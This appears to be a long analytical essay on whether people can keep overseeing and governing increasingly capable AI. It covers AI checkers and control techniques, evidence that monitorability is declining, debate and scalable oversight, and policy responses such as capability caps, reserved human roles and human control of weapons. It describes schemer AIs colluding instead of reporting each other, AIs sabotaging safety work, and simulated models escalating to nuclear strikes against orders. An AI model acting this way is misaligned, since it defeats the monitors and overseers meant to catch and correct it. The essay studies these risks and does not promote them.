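AI checkers could review all of it. If one checker misses 10% of harmful actions, and a second also misses 10% but makes unrelated mistakes, only 1% get past both. If the second misses the same actions as the first, as a copy of the same model probably would, 10% still get through. If the checkers are Schemers that side with the AI they are meant to watch, they might report nothing.

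In her essay on the heir, Cotra described the disagreement over whether people can stay in charge of systems they cannot check. Optimists think developers can reward models for reporting each other, so even a Sycophant would be useful because it wants approval. Pessimists expect most powerful models to be Schemers, which don't care about approval. In their view, once Schemers were collectively stronger than people, they would gain more by cooperating than by informing on each other. When she wrote the essay, Cotra gave significant weight to the pessimistic view.

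By the 2026 interview, Cotra was fairly hopeful about early systems. Researchers have developed "control" techniques, which aim to get useful work out of an AI safely even if it is trying to undermine them. Wiblin suggested that an untrustworthy AI would be least useful for alignment research, since it could sabotage the work meant to correct it. Cotra replied that it would have as much reason to sabotage other kinds of protection. For example, an AI that might one day want to threaten people with a biological weapon would do a bad job of helping them defend against one.

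Cotra thought the plan was most likely to fail because the companies wouldn't put enough effort into it. A company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 brilliant people might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety, because its competitors would be using their AI labour to get ahead. None of the companies had said what share it would set aside for safety.

She also pointed out that AI learns fastest where success is quick to recognise, as with code, which either runs or doesn't. A policy paper can win approval by seeming sensible, but it takes a year or more to find out whether a large project based on it works. AI may therefore become good at writing plans that people like before it becomes good at carrying them out. People would then be least able to check AI's work on long projects, where checking matters most.

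Cotra would like companies to publish the share of code changes that AI mostly writes and also mostly reviews. A laboratory where AI writes 90% of the code and engineers review all of it is in a very different position from one where AI also does the reviewing.

### The AI Security Institute's finding

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI systems are getting harder to check. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an AI agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. They tracked the model properties that make this possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

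This is a problem for AI monitors as well as human supervisors. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had warned in the institute's *Loss of Oversight* that oversight was likely to get harder. They drew on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review, whereas the December results come from tests of the models.

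The results show the direction of the trend but not how close monitoring is to failing. A monitor that misses more than it used to may still catch most of what matters, and developers can improve their monitors or limit what agents can do. But the results are evidence against the hope that better AI would automatically be easier to oversee.

More ambitious methods of checking are mostly still at the research stage. "Scalable oversight" means methods by which people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production, and no literature on how humans could oversee the huge volume of work that automated AI research would produce. It also notes that nobody has yet shown that control techniques make it safe to deploy a powerful AI that may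 be misaligned.

### When checking is easier than doing

*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay by Cotra's former manager Holden Karnofsky, retells the story of the heir but rejects the conclusion that people are doomed if powerful AI arrives before they know how to align it. One good reason for optimism is that people can often check work they couldn't have done. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is right.

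Computer scientists have extended this idea to problems whose answers are harder to check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes proof systems in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" convinces a weak "verifier" that the result of a hard computation is correct. A simple version uses two AI systems that disagree about a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for their result at the halfway point. If the results differ, the mistake must be in the first half; otherwise it must be in the second. The judge then repeats this process on the half that contains the mistake. After 20 rounds only one step is left, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million, and the judge can check that step by hand.

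This works only if each step has a definite answer and at least one of the two systems is honest. Mathematics and much of programming meet the first condition. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the evidence for checking AI step by step comes mainly from these fields, and that the open-ended work of AI agents often has no steps with answers to check. The minister could have the arithmetic in a budget checked this way, but not the judgment that it was wise to cut spending on schools.

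AI systems can also debate questions that have no such steps, each arguing for a different answer before a human judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments that compared this with having one AI adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate when they heard both sides. In versions with human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. The minister would therefore do better with two competing advisers than with one, at least on questions that evidence can settle.

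But debate doesn't remove a persuasive system's influence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can steer a judge by how it frames truthful evidence. For example, "nine in ten hospitals will stay open" and "one in ten hospitals will close" are both accurate, but a minister may react to them differently. Such framing matters most for decisions about values, where no later result will show that she chose wrongly.

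Rival systems also catch some kinds of mistakes better than others. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on a broad multiple-choice test, a model of the same size from a different family spotted errors as well as a much stronger one. On open-ended trivia questions, a stronger checker did better, probably because it knew things that the first model didn't. A country could therefore use competing models of similar ability to catch many ordinary errors, but the experiments didn't involve models trying to hide their mistakes.

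When the overseen system is trying to win, a large gap in ability is a serious problem. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes a study by Engels and colleagues that measured oversight in four games, including debates and a search for flaws hidden in computer code. They rated the systems on the Elo scale used in chess. They also examined chains of overseers, in which weaker systems help to supervise stronger ones. These chains succeeded less than 52% of the time when the supervised system was rated 400 points above the first overseer. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent expects to score about one point in eleven games, so oversight may be easier than winning. But a 52% success rate would be far too low for an army. The results also varied greatly between games, and some favoured the overseer.

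People already govern experts they can't match, partly by controlling the goals instead of the details. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes this for programmers who can no longer judge every change that AI makes to their code. The programmers would approve a few short, stable decisions about what the software must do, and automated checks would compare each change with those decisions. An AI might predict the consequences of a decision better than any engineer, but the paper argues that this doesn't entitle it to make the decision.

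This preserves formal authority, but preserves practical power only if the checks work. A programmer can require that a payment system never charges a customer twice and then test for it, but a government can't write a test for "keep the peace". It can, however, tell a central bank to keep inflation near 2%. Most members of parliament couldn't run the bank or an AI themselves, but they can see within a few years whether the bank has met its target, and change its leadership if it hasn't.

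This works partly because someone other than the bank measures prices. If the same AI set interest rates and compiled the inflation figures, parliament would need another way to check them, such as sending people to shops to record prices. Past results are also little help with decisions that come once in a generation. A government that asks its AI whether to go to war has too few past wars to judge the advice by, and if the advice is bad enough, the government may not survive to replace the AI.

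## Why would losing power matter if people lived well?

Suppose the AI's advice stayed good for decades. The finance minister still couldn't judge the budgets it drafted, and the country still couldn't do without it. But nobody would be poor, the hospitals would be excellent and there would be no wars, so it isn't obvious what anyone would object to.

Depending on others is not bad in itself. An infant depends on her parents for everything, and they don't wrong her by looking after her. A patient in intensive care depends on nurses he has never met. Iceland has no army and relies on its NATO allies for defence, yet Icelanders are as free as other Europeans. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) holds in *Domination and Subordination* that people can need many things and still be free, as long as they don't depend on someone else's will in the choices that matter most.

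These kinds of dependence also have limits. The infant will grow up, and until then a court can protect her from cruel parents. The patient's family can move him to another hospital, and Iceland can look for other allies. People in a permanent obsolescence regime might have no such way out. Even if they never needed one, there are three separate arguments that they would have lost something. They could lose their good life if others chose to withdraw it, they could not correct their society's mistakes, and they would lose self-government, which may be valuable whatever its results.

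### Rich people with little influence

The comfortable country is an example of relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that some things could still be abundant even in absolute disempowerment. If machine thinking were cheap, people might have endless entertainment in virtual worlds but be unable to afford land or energy.

Absolute disempowerment would clearly be terrible, but Kulveit and colleagues also count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, even if life never gets worse than it is today, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends of their own choosing. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while the share that people direct falls from 100% to 1%. People would be ten times as rich as today, but the other 99% might go into vast computing projects that no human understands or cares about. If people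 had kept control of even half the economy, they would have had 500 times today's resources for medicine, exploration or whatever else they came to value.

How bad this is depends on what happens to the other 99%. If it benefits nobody, the waste is immense, although a family with ten times its old income might not worry about it. If it supports other beings who have good lives, it may not be a waste at all.

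Kulveit and colleagues are more hesitant about culture. They compare humanity's possible future to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. They call a similar outcome for human culture "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to steer culture away from harmful ideas.

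### Welfare that depends on goodwill

The protection argument is that people who live well only because someone more powerful is generous can lose everything if the generosity stops. A woman whose rich son pays her rent may live better than a neighbour on a state pension, but she could lose her home if she quarrels with him, while the neighbour's pension does not depend on her family's goodwill.

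Small risks add up over a long time. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the arrangement starts to harm people, perhaps because the AI's goals change or someone worse takes control of it. The chance that this happens within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Now suppose people keep enough power to correct nine failures in ten. Sienicki and Sienicki write the risk that a catastrophe leads to a permanent loss as

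p(1 − Q)

where p is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability of avoiding permanent loss if it happens. Applied to a single year, this gives 0.01 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.1%. Over a century the risk is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%.

The power to correct failures therefore lowers the risk here as much as making the AI ten times more reliable would. But it only postpones the problem, because a yearly risk of 0.1% also adds up to about 63% over a thousand years.

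The 1% is made up, and the yearly risk need not stay the same. If it started at 1% and halved every decade, the total risk without any correction would level off at about 18%. Most of the risk might also come at the beginning. If there were a 10% chance that the AI was disloyal from the start, and a loyal one never changed, the total risk would be 10% whether the arrangement lasted a century or a thousand years.

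People who govern themselves also fail often. Elected governments have started disastrous wars and persecuted minorities. The protection argument therefore depends on how often people and the AI each fail, and how many of those failures can be corrected. If people can correct nine in ten of their own failures and nobody can correct the AI's, people are at least as safe governing themselves as long as they fail no more than ten times as often as the AI. Beyond that, they would be safer under the AI.

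If the AI were fully aligned with its owners, everyone else would depend on the owners' goodwill instead. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that plausibly "no human can be trusted with that amount of power".

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Suppose the goodwill is certain to last forever. A society that couldn't change course would still be stuck with whatever it had got wrong.

If Britain had handed its government in 1800 to a machine that permanently carried out the nation's settled wishes of that time, slavery would still be legal in the colonies and no woman would have the vote. The machine would have done what it was set up to do, and many of the people who set it up would have been satisfied with it. People today probably hold beliefs that are just as seriously mistaken, but they can't tell which ones.

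A better machine could follow people's wishes as they changed. That would leave people in charge, so proposing it mostly concedes the irreversibility argument. The machine might well improve on human morality by itself instead, but people who couldn't follow its reasoning would find it hard to tell whether its morals had improved or its goals had drifted.

It can be worth paying something to keep the ability to change course. Suppose that permanent rule by AI is worth 100 a year on some scale of how well people live, and that human rule is worth only 95, because people make worse decisions. After 20 years, there is a 10% chance that people discover something they had got badly wrong, and that putting it right raises the value to 200. From then on, human rule is worth an average of

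0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 95 = 105.5

a year. It makes up for its earlier losses about 38 years after the start and stays ahead from then on. If the chance of such a discovery were only 4%, human rule would never catch up.

The irreversibility argument applies only to permanent losses of power, and a long period of dependence doesn't prove that a loss is permanent. If a country had relied on AI for fifty years but could go back to governing itself within five, the argument would give it no reason to regret those fifty years, although it would be wise to check from time to time that it could still do so.

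### The slave with a kind master

Self-government might also matter for its own sake. The best-known argument for this comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that goes back to ancient Rome. Its central example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him.

If freedom means being left alone, a slave whose master rarely interferes with him is quite free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* develops the example to show how odd that is. Suppose the slave gets better at reading his master's moods and keeping him happy, so the master interferes less and less. By that definition, the slave would be getting freer every year, although he would still be a slave.

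Pettit concludes that freedom is the absence of domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it or credibly threatening to do any of these. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of a building with open doors. The people inside are free only if there is also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without consequence.

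The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this to AI. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of a future in which computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind. People would have good reason to flatter a superintelligent AI and to plan their lives around its likely reactions. Even if it were certain never to harm them, it could if it wanted to, and Sparrow thinks that is enough to make them unfree. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously has a strong reason to stop the research that might produce it.

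Pettit asks whether people are secure enough to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Laws and social norms can usually make people that secure. He doesn't require complete protection, which would be impossible because a strong neighbour could always hit a weak one.

You can also give someone power over you without making them your master. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. When Bob refuses her a drink that evening, he is following her instructions. An AI that stopped the finance minister from borrowing too much could be like Bob, if parliament had told it to do so and could change the rule.

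Parliament would have to be able to change the rule in practice. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a formal right to overrule an AI is not enough if people cannot use it. In the terms used here, freedom from domination requires practical power as well as formal authority. A minister who could refuse a budget only by bankrupting the country would lack practical power.

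The example is persuasive partly because of the protection argument, since the kind master might die and leave his slaves to a cruel son. Joseph Priestley, writing in the eighteenth century, said of the lightly taxed American colonies that a power which could take one penny from them could also take their last. To find out whether self-government is good in itself, we have to imagine a master who is certain to stay kind. Some people will feel that the slave still has a complaint, while others will feel that most of it has gone.

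Losing power would still matter to anyone who would rather run their own life a little worse than have a wise guardian run it for them. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes hypothetical people who let an AI choose their dinner, job, partner and vote because deciding is tiring, and calls them "happy slaves". They might be healthier and better matched to their jobs and partners than people who chose for themselves, but they would have done very little to shape their own lives.

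### Can a system without interests dominate anyone?

Pettit thinks that only agents can dominate, and that they must know they have the power to interfere. A flood can destroy a village without dominating it. On this view, whether people under AI rule would be dominated depends partly on whether the AI is an agent that knows it can interfere with them.

An AI probably wouldn't need feelings, or a welfare of its own, to dominate people. Pettit allows that a collective agent such as a company, which has no feelings, can dominate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives a common republican test for whether something can dominate, which is whether it can act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. Unlike a formula that predicts crop yields, an AI agent that pursued goals, predicted what people would do and knew how to stop them might pass this test even if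 it had no experiences.

If the AI is only a tool, a person may control it. The encyclopedia describes warehouses where algorithms assign work, cut workers' hours and even dismiss them, usually with no way for them to contest the decision. An employer who could change the algorithm dominates the workers through it.

The hardest case is if nobody could change the system. On Pettit's view, the workers would then have no master, however badly off they were. Other philosophers think that a social system can dominate people by itself. On one reading of Karl Marx, the market dominates factory owners as well as workers, since an owner must produce whatever is most profitable or go out of business. This is similar to Emerson's idea that a relationship can control both sides, and it applies to governments that keep using AI only because their rivals do.

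The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, thinks the main evil is subordination, or ranking below another person. He defines this as a relation only between human beings, so living under an AI would not make anyone its inferior. That would be a reason to prefer an AI to a king. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but less so than subordination.

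A different question is whether a perfectly aligned AI would dominate people at all. Pettit says it normally takes an external check on the powerful to reduce domination. An inner trait counts only if it leaves them unable to interfere with others, as a deep-seated neurosis might. Sparrow doubts that an AI unable to want to harm people would still be an agent. The philosopher Morgan Luck disagrees in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but are still agents. If Luck is right, an AI might be powerful, intelligent and unable to turn against anyone, and it is unclear whether even Pettit should call such an AI a master.

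Even if they lived well, people would not be governing themselves. They could lose self-government without anyone taking it from them, because the citizens of a country that ran on autopilot would have no more say over its direction than they would under a master.

### If AI makes better decisions

Keeping humans in charge of decisions can harm the people those decisions affect. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book reviewing the roughly 20 studies that had compared experts' predictions about people with those of statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in every study, counting as a tie one that Meehl had scored for the experts based on faulty statistics. Many of the formulas weren't the best available, and in several studies the experts had information that the formulas lacked.

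Later research supports Meehl. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. If a hospital's doctors correctly judge 7,000 patients out of 10,000, a method that is 10% more accurate gets another 700 right, and those 700 patients might place little value on the doctors' right to decide.

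In *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026), the economist Jason Collins writes that he has often argued for handing more decisions to AI, but he also fears that competition will take this so far that people end up with no part in the decisions.

These studies support using machines to make predictions, while people choose what to predict and check whether the predictions come true. A parole board can use a formula to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, but the board must still decide how much risk to accept for the sake of the prisoner's freedom. The board can also stop using the formula next year. Meehl's evidence is therefore no objection to the irreversibility argument, since people can use better methods without making them permanent.

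AI might eventually also become better than people at choosing goals. Rost considers this the strongest case for AI rule and thinks nobody should dismiss it. But people would need a measure of success that the AI doesn't control, just as they need independent inflation figures to judge a central bank. If only the AI could tell whether the official measures of health and happiness captured what people cared about, its high scores would prove little. The protection argument still holds for a similar reason. A brilliant administrator could be disloyal, and its skill would make it more dangerous.

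Rost also cites what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that someone who knows best has a right to rule. A surgeon may be certain that an operation would help, but she still needs the patient's consent.

Automation can even make people freer. A benefits claimant may be at the mercy of a clerk who dislikes him. Discussing Pettit's theory, Sparks and Jayaram point out that automation reduces the need for human discretion in administering the law. Under a fixed public rule, the clerk's dislike wouldn't affect the claim. The danger is that people then depend on whoever writes and runs the system. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that people's basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems, and that some systems that look innocent dominate citizens.

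Luck makes the best moral case for letting an AI overrule people. He imagines that a friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent. People then decide to protect their luxury by attacking every alien civilisation that might threaten it. If the AI can't act against human interests, people end up destroying or dominating all other sentient life. If it can, it stops them. Luck thinks the AI that can intervene is plainly better, even though it dominates people and the other doesn't. He also points out that Sparrow's argument would give everyone a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since a perfectly good God could also interfere at will.

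Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop them when it is right to do so. He isn't confident that a super-AI would be the right kind of agent to do the stopping. But his example shows that self-government is only one consideration among others, and that it matters more in choosing a country's holidays than in preventing its destruction. If handing over power were the only way to prevent a nuclear war, few people would insist on keeping it.

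### If most people have little influence now

A voter in a country of 50 million will almost certainly never cast the deciding vote in a national election. Most people have no say in what their employer makes or whether their country goes to war, and billions live under governments they can't vote out. It is fair to ask what a garment worker in a dictatorship would lose if an AI replaced the dictator.

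The argument that people would lose self-government fails for someone who has none to lose. It is stronger in a democracy, where citizens govern as a group even though each has only a tiny part in it. If all 50 million voters in a country lost the vote, each would lose very little influence, but together they would lose all control over their government. Someone who cares only about their own influence may reasonably not mind this.

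The protection argument still holds when individuals have little influence, because people can protect each other. The encyclopedia's article on domination describes the philosopher Thomas Simpson's idea that citizens can restrain a government without being organised, because a single outrage could bring them all onto the streets. A man who has never voted or protested is safer because his government fears the people who might. The history of leverage suggests that this protection is unreliable.

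Irreversibility matters most to people with the least influence now, because they have the most to gain from change. Dictatorships can end when the dictator dies and his generals fight over who succeeds him. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst regimes in history relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. A state that relied on AI instead might not have this weakness. Even if a garment worker were better off on the day AI took over, her granddaughter could be worse off than under any dictator, with no prospect of outliving the regime.

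### If AI systems have interests of their own

So far, only human welfare has counted. If some AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, permanent human control over them might be as unjust as one nation's rule over another.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) asks whether and when an AI could become a thinking self that pursues its own intentions, and argues that people would then have to redefine their relationship with it. An AI might get only some of a person's rights, such as the right to sign contracts but no protection from being shut down.

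Pettit's argument would count against human owners if an AI cared about its own future. An owner who could delete such an AI at will would put it in the position of the slave, however kind the owner was. Sparrow acknowledges a "profound tension" between AI's freedom and that of humans. Not building such systems would avoid the problem only if nobody has built them already.

The strongest objection to treating relative disempowerment as a disaster is that, if AI systems had good lives and outnumbered humans a thousand to one, people might have no more right to direct the whole economy than the citizens of Belgium have to direct the world's. Under the argument from self-government, people would be entitled to run their own affairs, and perhaps to share in decisions that affected everybody, but not to rule. The protection argument would still apply, but to both humans and AI systems, because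 each could suffer if the other had unchecked power.

Uncertainty about AI's interests strengthens the irreversibility argument. Permanent human control could mean mistreating trillions of beings forever, while a permanent transfer of power could leave the world to machines that feel nothing and get no good from it. An AI's ability to rule people might also be unrelated to whether it has interests, so people could not judge what they owed it by how powerful it was. Making either arrangement permanent would be reckless while nobody knows how to settle these questions.

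### If the law protects people

People don't have to be in charge to be secure. Luxembourg is safe and rich although it doesn't run Europe, and a frail pensioner can live safely among people who could easily rob her. Perhaps people could live on their savings and shares in an economy run by AI systems, with the law protecting their property. AI-run companies would need contracts and property rights too, and might avoid setting a precedent by confiscating anyone's assets.

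Republicans could accept some versions of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one school holds that power isn't arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone knows. On that view, people could be free under laws they had no part in making. The encyclopedia adds that markets need not involve domination, but people in desperate need may submit to an exploitative employer. An unconditional basic income might prevent that.

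Good laws are the strongest objection to the argument that people need power to protect themselves, because they mean people don't have to rely on goodwill. But somebody has to enforce the laws against those who would gain by breaking them. The United States made hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them when it was strong enough to do so. If AI systems staffed the courts and the police, people's rights would depend on how reliably those systems were aligned.

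People could also become poor without anyone breaking the law. Suppose their incomes grow by 2% a year, while competition from AI-run companies raises the price of land and energy by 5% a year. After 50 years, people could afford less than a quarter as much land and energy as at the start (1.02^50 / 1.05^50 ≈ 0.23). Their relative disempowerment would have begun to become absolute. A new law could reserve some land for people, but only if they had enough practical power to get it passed.

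For the same reason, an irreversible loss of power would matter even if people lived well. However fair a legal system is today, it contains mistakes, and people who can't amend it will have to live with them.

Self-government would suffer most if people lived well but lost power. Many foreigners live in Switzerland for decades without a vote in national elections. The law protects them and their property, and most of them seem to think that a good life there is worth the loss of influence. But they can move back home or apply for citizenship.

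## What could keep people able to decide?

People could not escape a worldwide obsolescence regime by moving to another country, so they would have to protect their ability to decide while they still had it.

Governments could stop AI from becoming good enough to replace people, or let it become that good but reserve certain decisions for humans. They could spread control of AI more widely, so that people who lost leverage as workers gained some as owners or clients. They could also track how much influence people were losing and agree with other governments on when to stop.

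Kulveit and colleagues, who have suggested measures of nearly all these kinds, admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. But some proposals hold up better than others:

| Proposal | Does it work in one country alone? | Main cost | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability | For a while, until rivals overtake it | Later cures, slower growth | Practical power, while the limits hold |
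| Reserved roles in courts and government | Mostly | Slower and sometimes worse decisions | Practical power if the person can really refuse, otherwise formal authority |
| Human control of weapons | No | A higher risk of defeat if rivals cheat | The same |
| Personal AI representatives | Yes | Small | Better use of any leverage they still have |
| Broad ownership of AI companies | Only where the companies are | Possibly less investment | Income, and some power if they control the votes |
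| AI bound to law | At home, yes | Slower government | Practical power for whoever can block an order |
| Measuring human influence | Yes | Small | Nothing directly, but a warning |

### Limits on capability

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, because such a system could replace a person outright. He worries less about systems with only one or two of these properties, such as AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human but can't do anything else.

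Aguirre would cap the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be strictly liable for the harm it caused, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps through those companies, partly with security features built into the chips.

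Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead of such systems. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, suggests giving powerful tools to biologists and doctors rather than building "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". People would make the important decisions. If a tool acted on its own, its developer would have to state the probability of failure and justify the figure. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. When Aguirre wrote, programmers could prove such things only about fairly short programs, but he expected AI to help with longer ones.

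With Tool AI, people would still have to operate the tools, so soldiers, officials and engineers would keep much of their leverage. It would not strictly prevent the obsolescence regime, though, because an army with excellent AI tools would still beat one that refused them.

Holding AI at that stage would take constant effort. If better software cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year, then after three years a developer could do under the cap what would once have taken 27 times as much computing power. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the cap. Companies could also chain tools together. Aguirre likes such combinations as long as people can monitor them, but a company could work faster by removing the people who pass work between the tools, and the resulting system would be much like the ones he wants to ban.

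### The campaign to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre helped found, organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for the prohibition to last until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed "safely and controllably" and strong public support. The preamble's list of concerns starts with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment".

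The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Coda Story reported over 53,000 signatures in about a week, and the total later passed 71,000. In the organisers' own polling, which Mowshowitz cites in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

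The conditions for lifting the ban do not fully address the worry about obsolescence. A superintelligent AI could be safe and controllable enough to satisfy the scientists, yet leave everyone without leverage because it did every job better than people. The only remaining condition would be public support, which people might well give if they expected free medicine and a generous income.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced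 systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. That standard is much lower than outperforming everyone at nearly everything, and the leading models of late 2026 may already meet it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Developers who risk 20 years in prison need a clearer definition of what is illegal.

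The bill also covers any AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". But people could be disempowered gradually without any plan, if a thousand specialised systems each replaced one kind of official. This could happen even if none of those systems could overthrow a government.

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but he opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and unilateral. The sponsors want the United States to seek agreements with other countries, but the domestic ban would not wait for those agreements. If American laboratories were eight months ahead and paused while their rivals kept up their pace, the rivals would catch up in eight months. That might be long enough to write safety rules, but it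 would not keep people competitive for decades.

### When a required signature becomes a formality

A government could instead allow very capable AI but require a human to make or approve certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this for critical decisions in general, along with restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets. Aguirre singles out court cases and matters of life and death.

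Suppose a judge has to sign every sentence that an AI recommends. She has 24 minutes for each case if she hears 20 in an eight-hour day, but only two minutes if she hears 240, which is little more than enough to read the AI's summary. Her signature becomes a formality if she has no time to think, sees only what the AI shows her, would damage her career by refusing, or has no other way to settle the case.

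Lawmakers could limit a judge's caseload, give her the original evidence, protect her from dismissal and let her send doubtful cases to a full trial. This would be expensive, because the courts would need 12 times as many judges if each case took 24 minutes instead of two. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in key fields, which could include the courts.

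Inspectors could test whether a judge catches an AI's mistakes by slipping 50 wrong recommendations into her year's cases and, before they took effect, withdrawing any she signed. Her signature would be a real safeguard if she caught 45 of them, but only a formality if she caught two. Inspectors would learn little from counting her refusals, because a judge who never refuses may be careless or may be working with an AI that is nearly always right. The test works only where inspectors know the right answer. To stay good at catching mistakes, the judge would probably have to decide some cases without AI.

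Courts are a good place to reserve roles for humans because a country loses little if its neighbours automate their courts. Companies might take some commercial disputes abroad to get a faster ruling, but murder trials would stay in the country. In other fields, the more a rule costs, the more people gain by evading it. Kulveit and colleagues think companies may have strong incentives to delegate to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". They also fear that the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least power, so they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

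### Human control of weapons

A state may lose a war if it keeps humans in command of its army and its rivals do not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests that the best form of arms control might be for each state to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. A state could want this without trusting enemy officers, as long as it thinks them less dangerous than a fully autonomous system that pursues military objectives without compassion.

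Their main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. In September 1983, a computer and satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Procedure required Petrov to notify his leaders, who might have fired back, but he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. His ability to overrule it made Americans safer that day. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles.

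One lucky case doesn't prove that officers judge alarms better than machines, since a different officer might dismiss a real attack. But a state that can still retaliate after a first strike loses much less by waiting during a real attack than by starting a nuclear war in response to a false alarm.

Fujimoto and Benz also cite simulations in which language models played national leaders. All five models in one study tended to escalate conflicts, and in a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Those models are old and the wars were simulated, so we can infer little from the results about the systems that armies might use today.

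Human control of weapons is difficult to verify. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. But no instrument can detect whether a human is in control of a weapon, and a single software setting might be the only difference between a drone that needs human permission and one that doesn't. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that biological weapons are a discouraging precedent, because governments have failed for decades to agree on a way to verify the ban on them. They also note that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

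Verification need not be perfect to help, however. In the earlier example of two states that both preferred human command, each had to be more than 83% sure of the other, because a state that kept human command while its rival automated would get 0. Suppose inspectors could give it enough warning to respond, so that it got 4 instead. If q is the chance that the rival keeps human command, the state does better to keep it too when

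10q + 4(1 − q) > 9q + 5(1 − q)

which means when q is above 50%. The catch is that a state can respond in time only if it has an automated force ready to switch on, and such a force also makes it easier to cheat. The warning would therefore have to come well before the cheating paid off.

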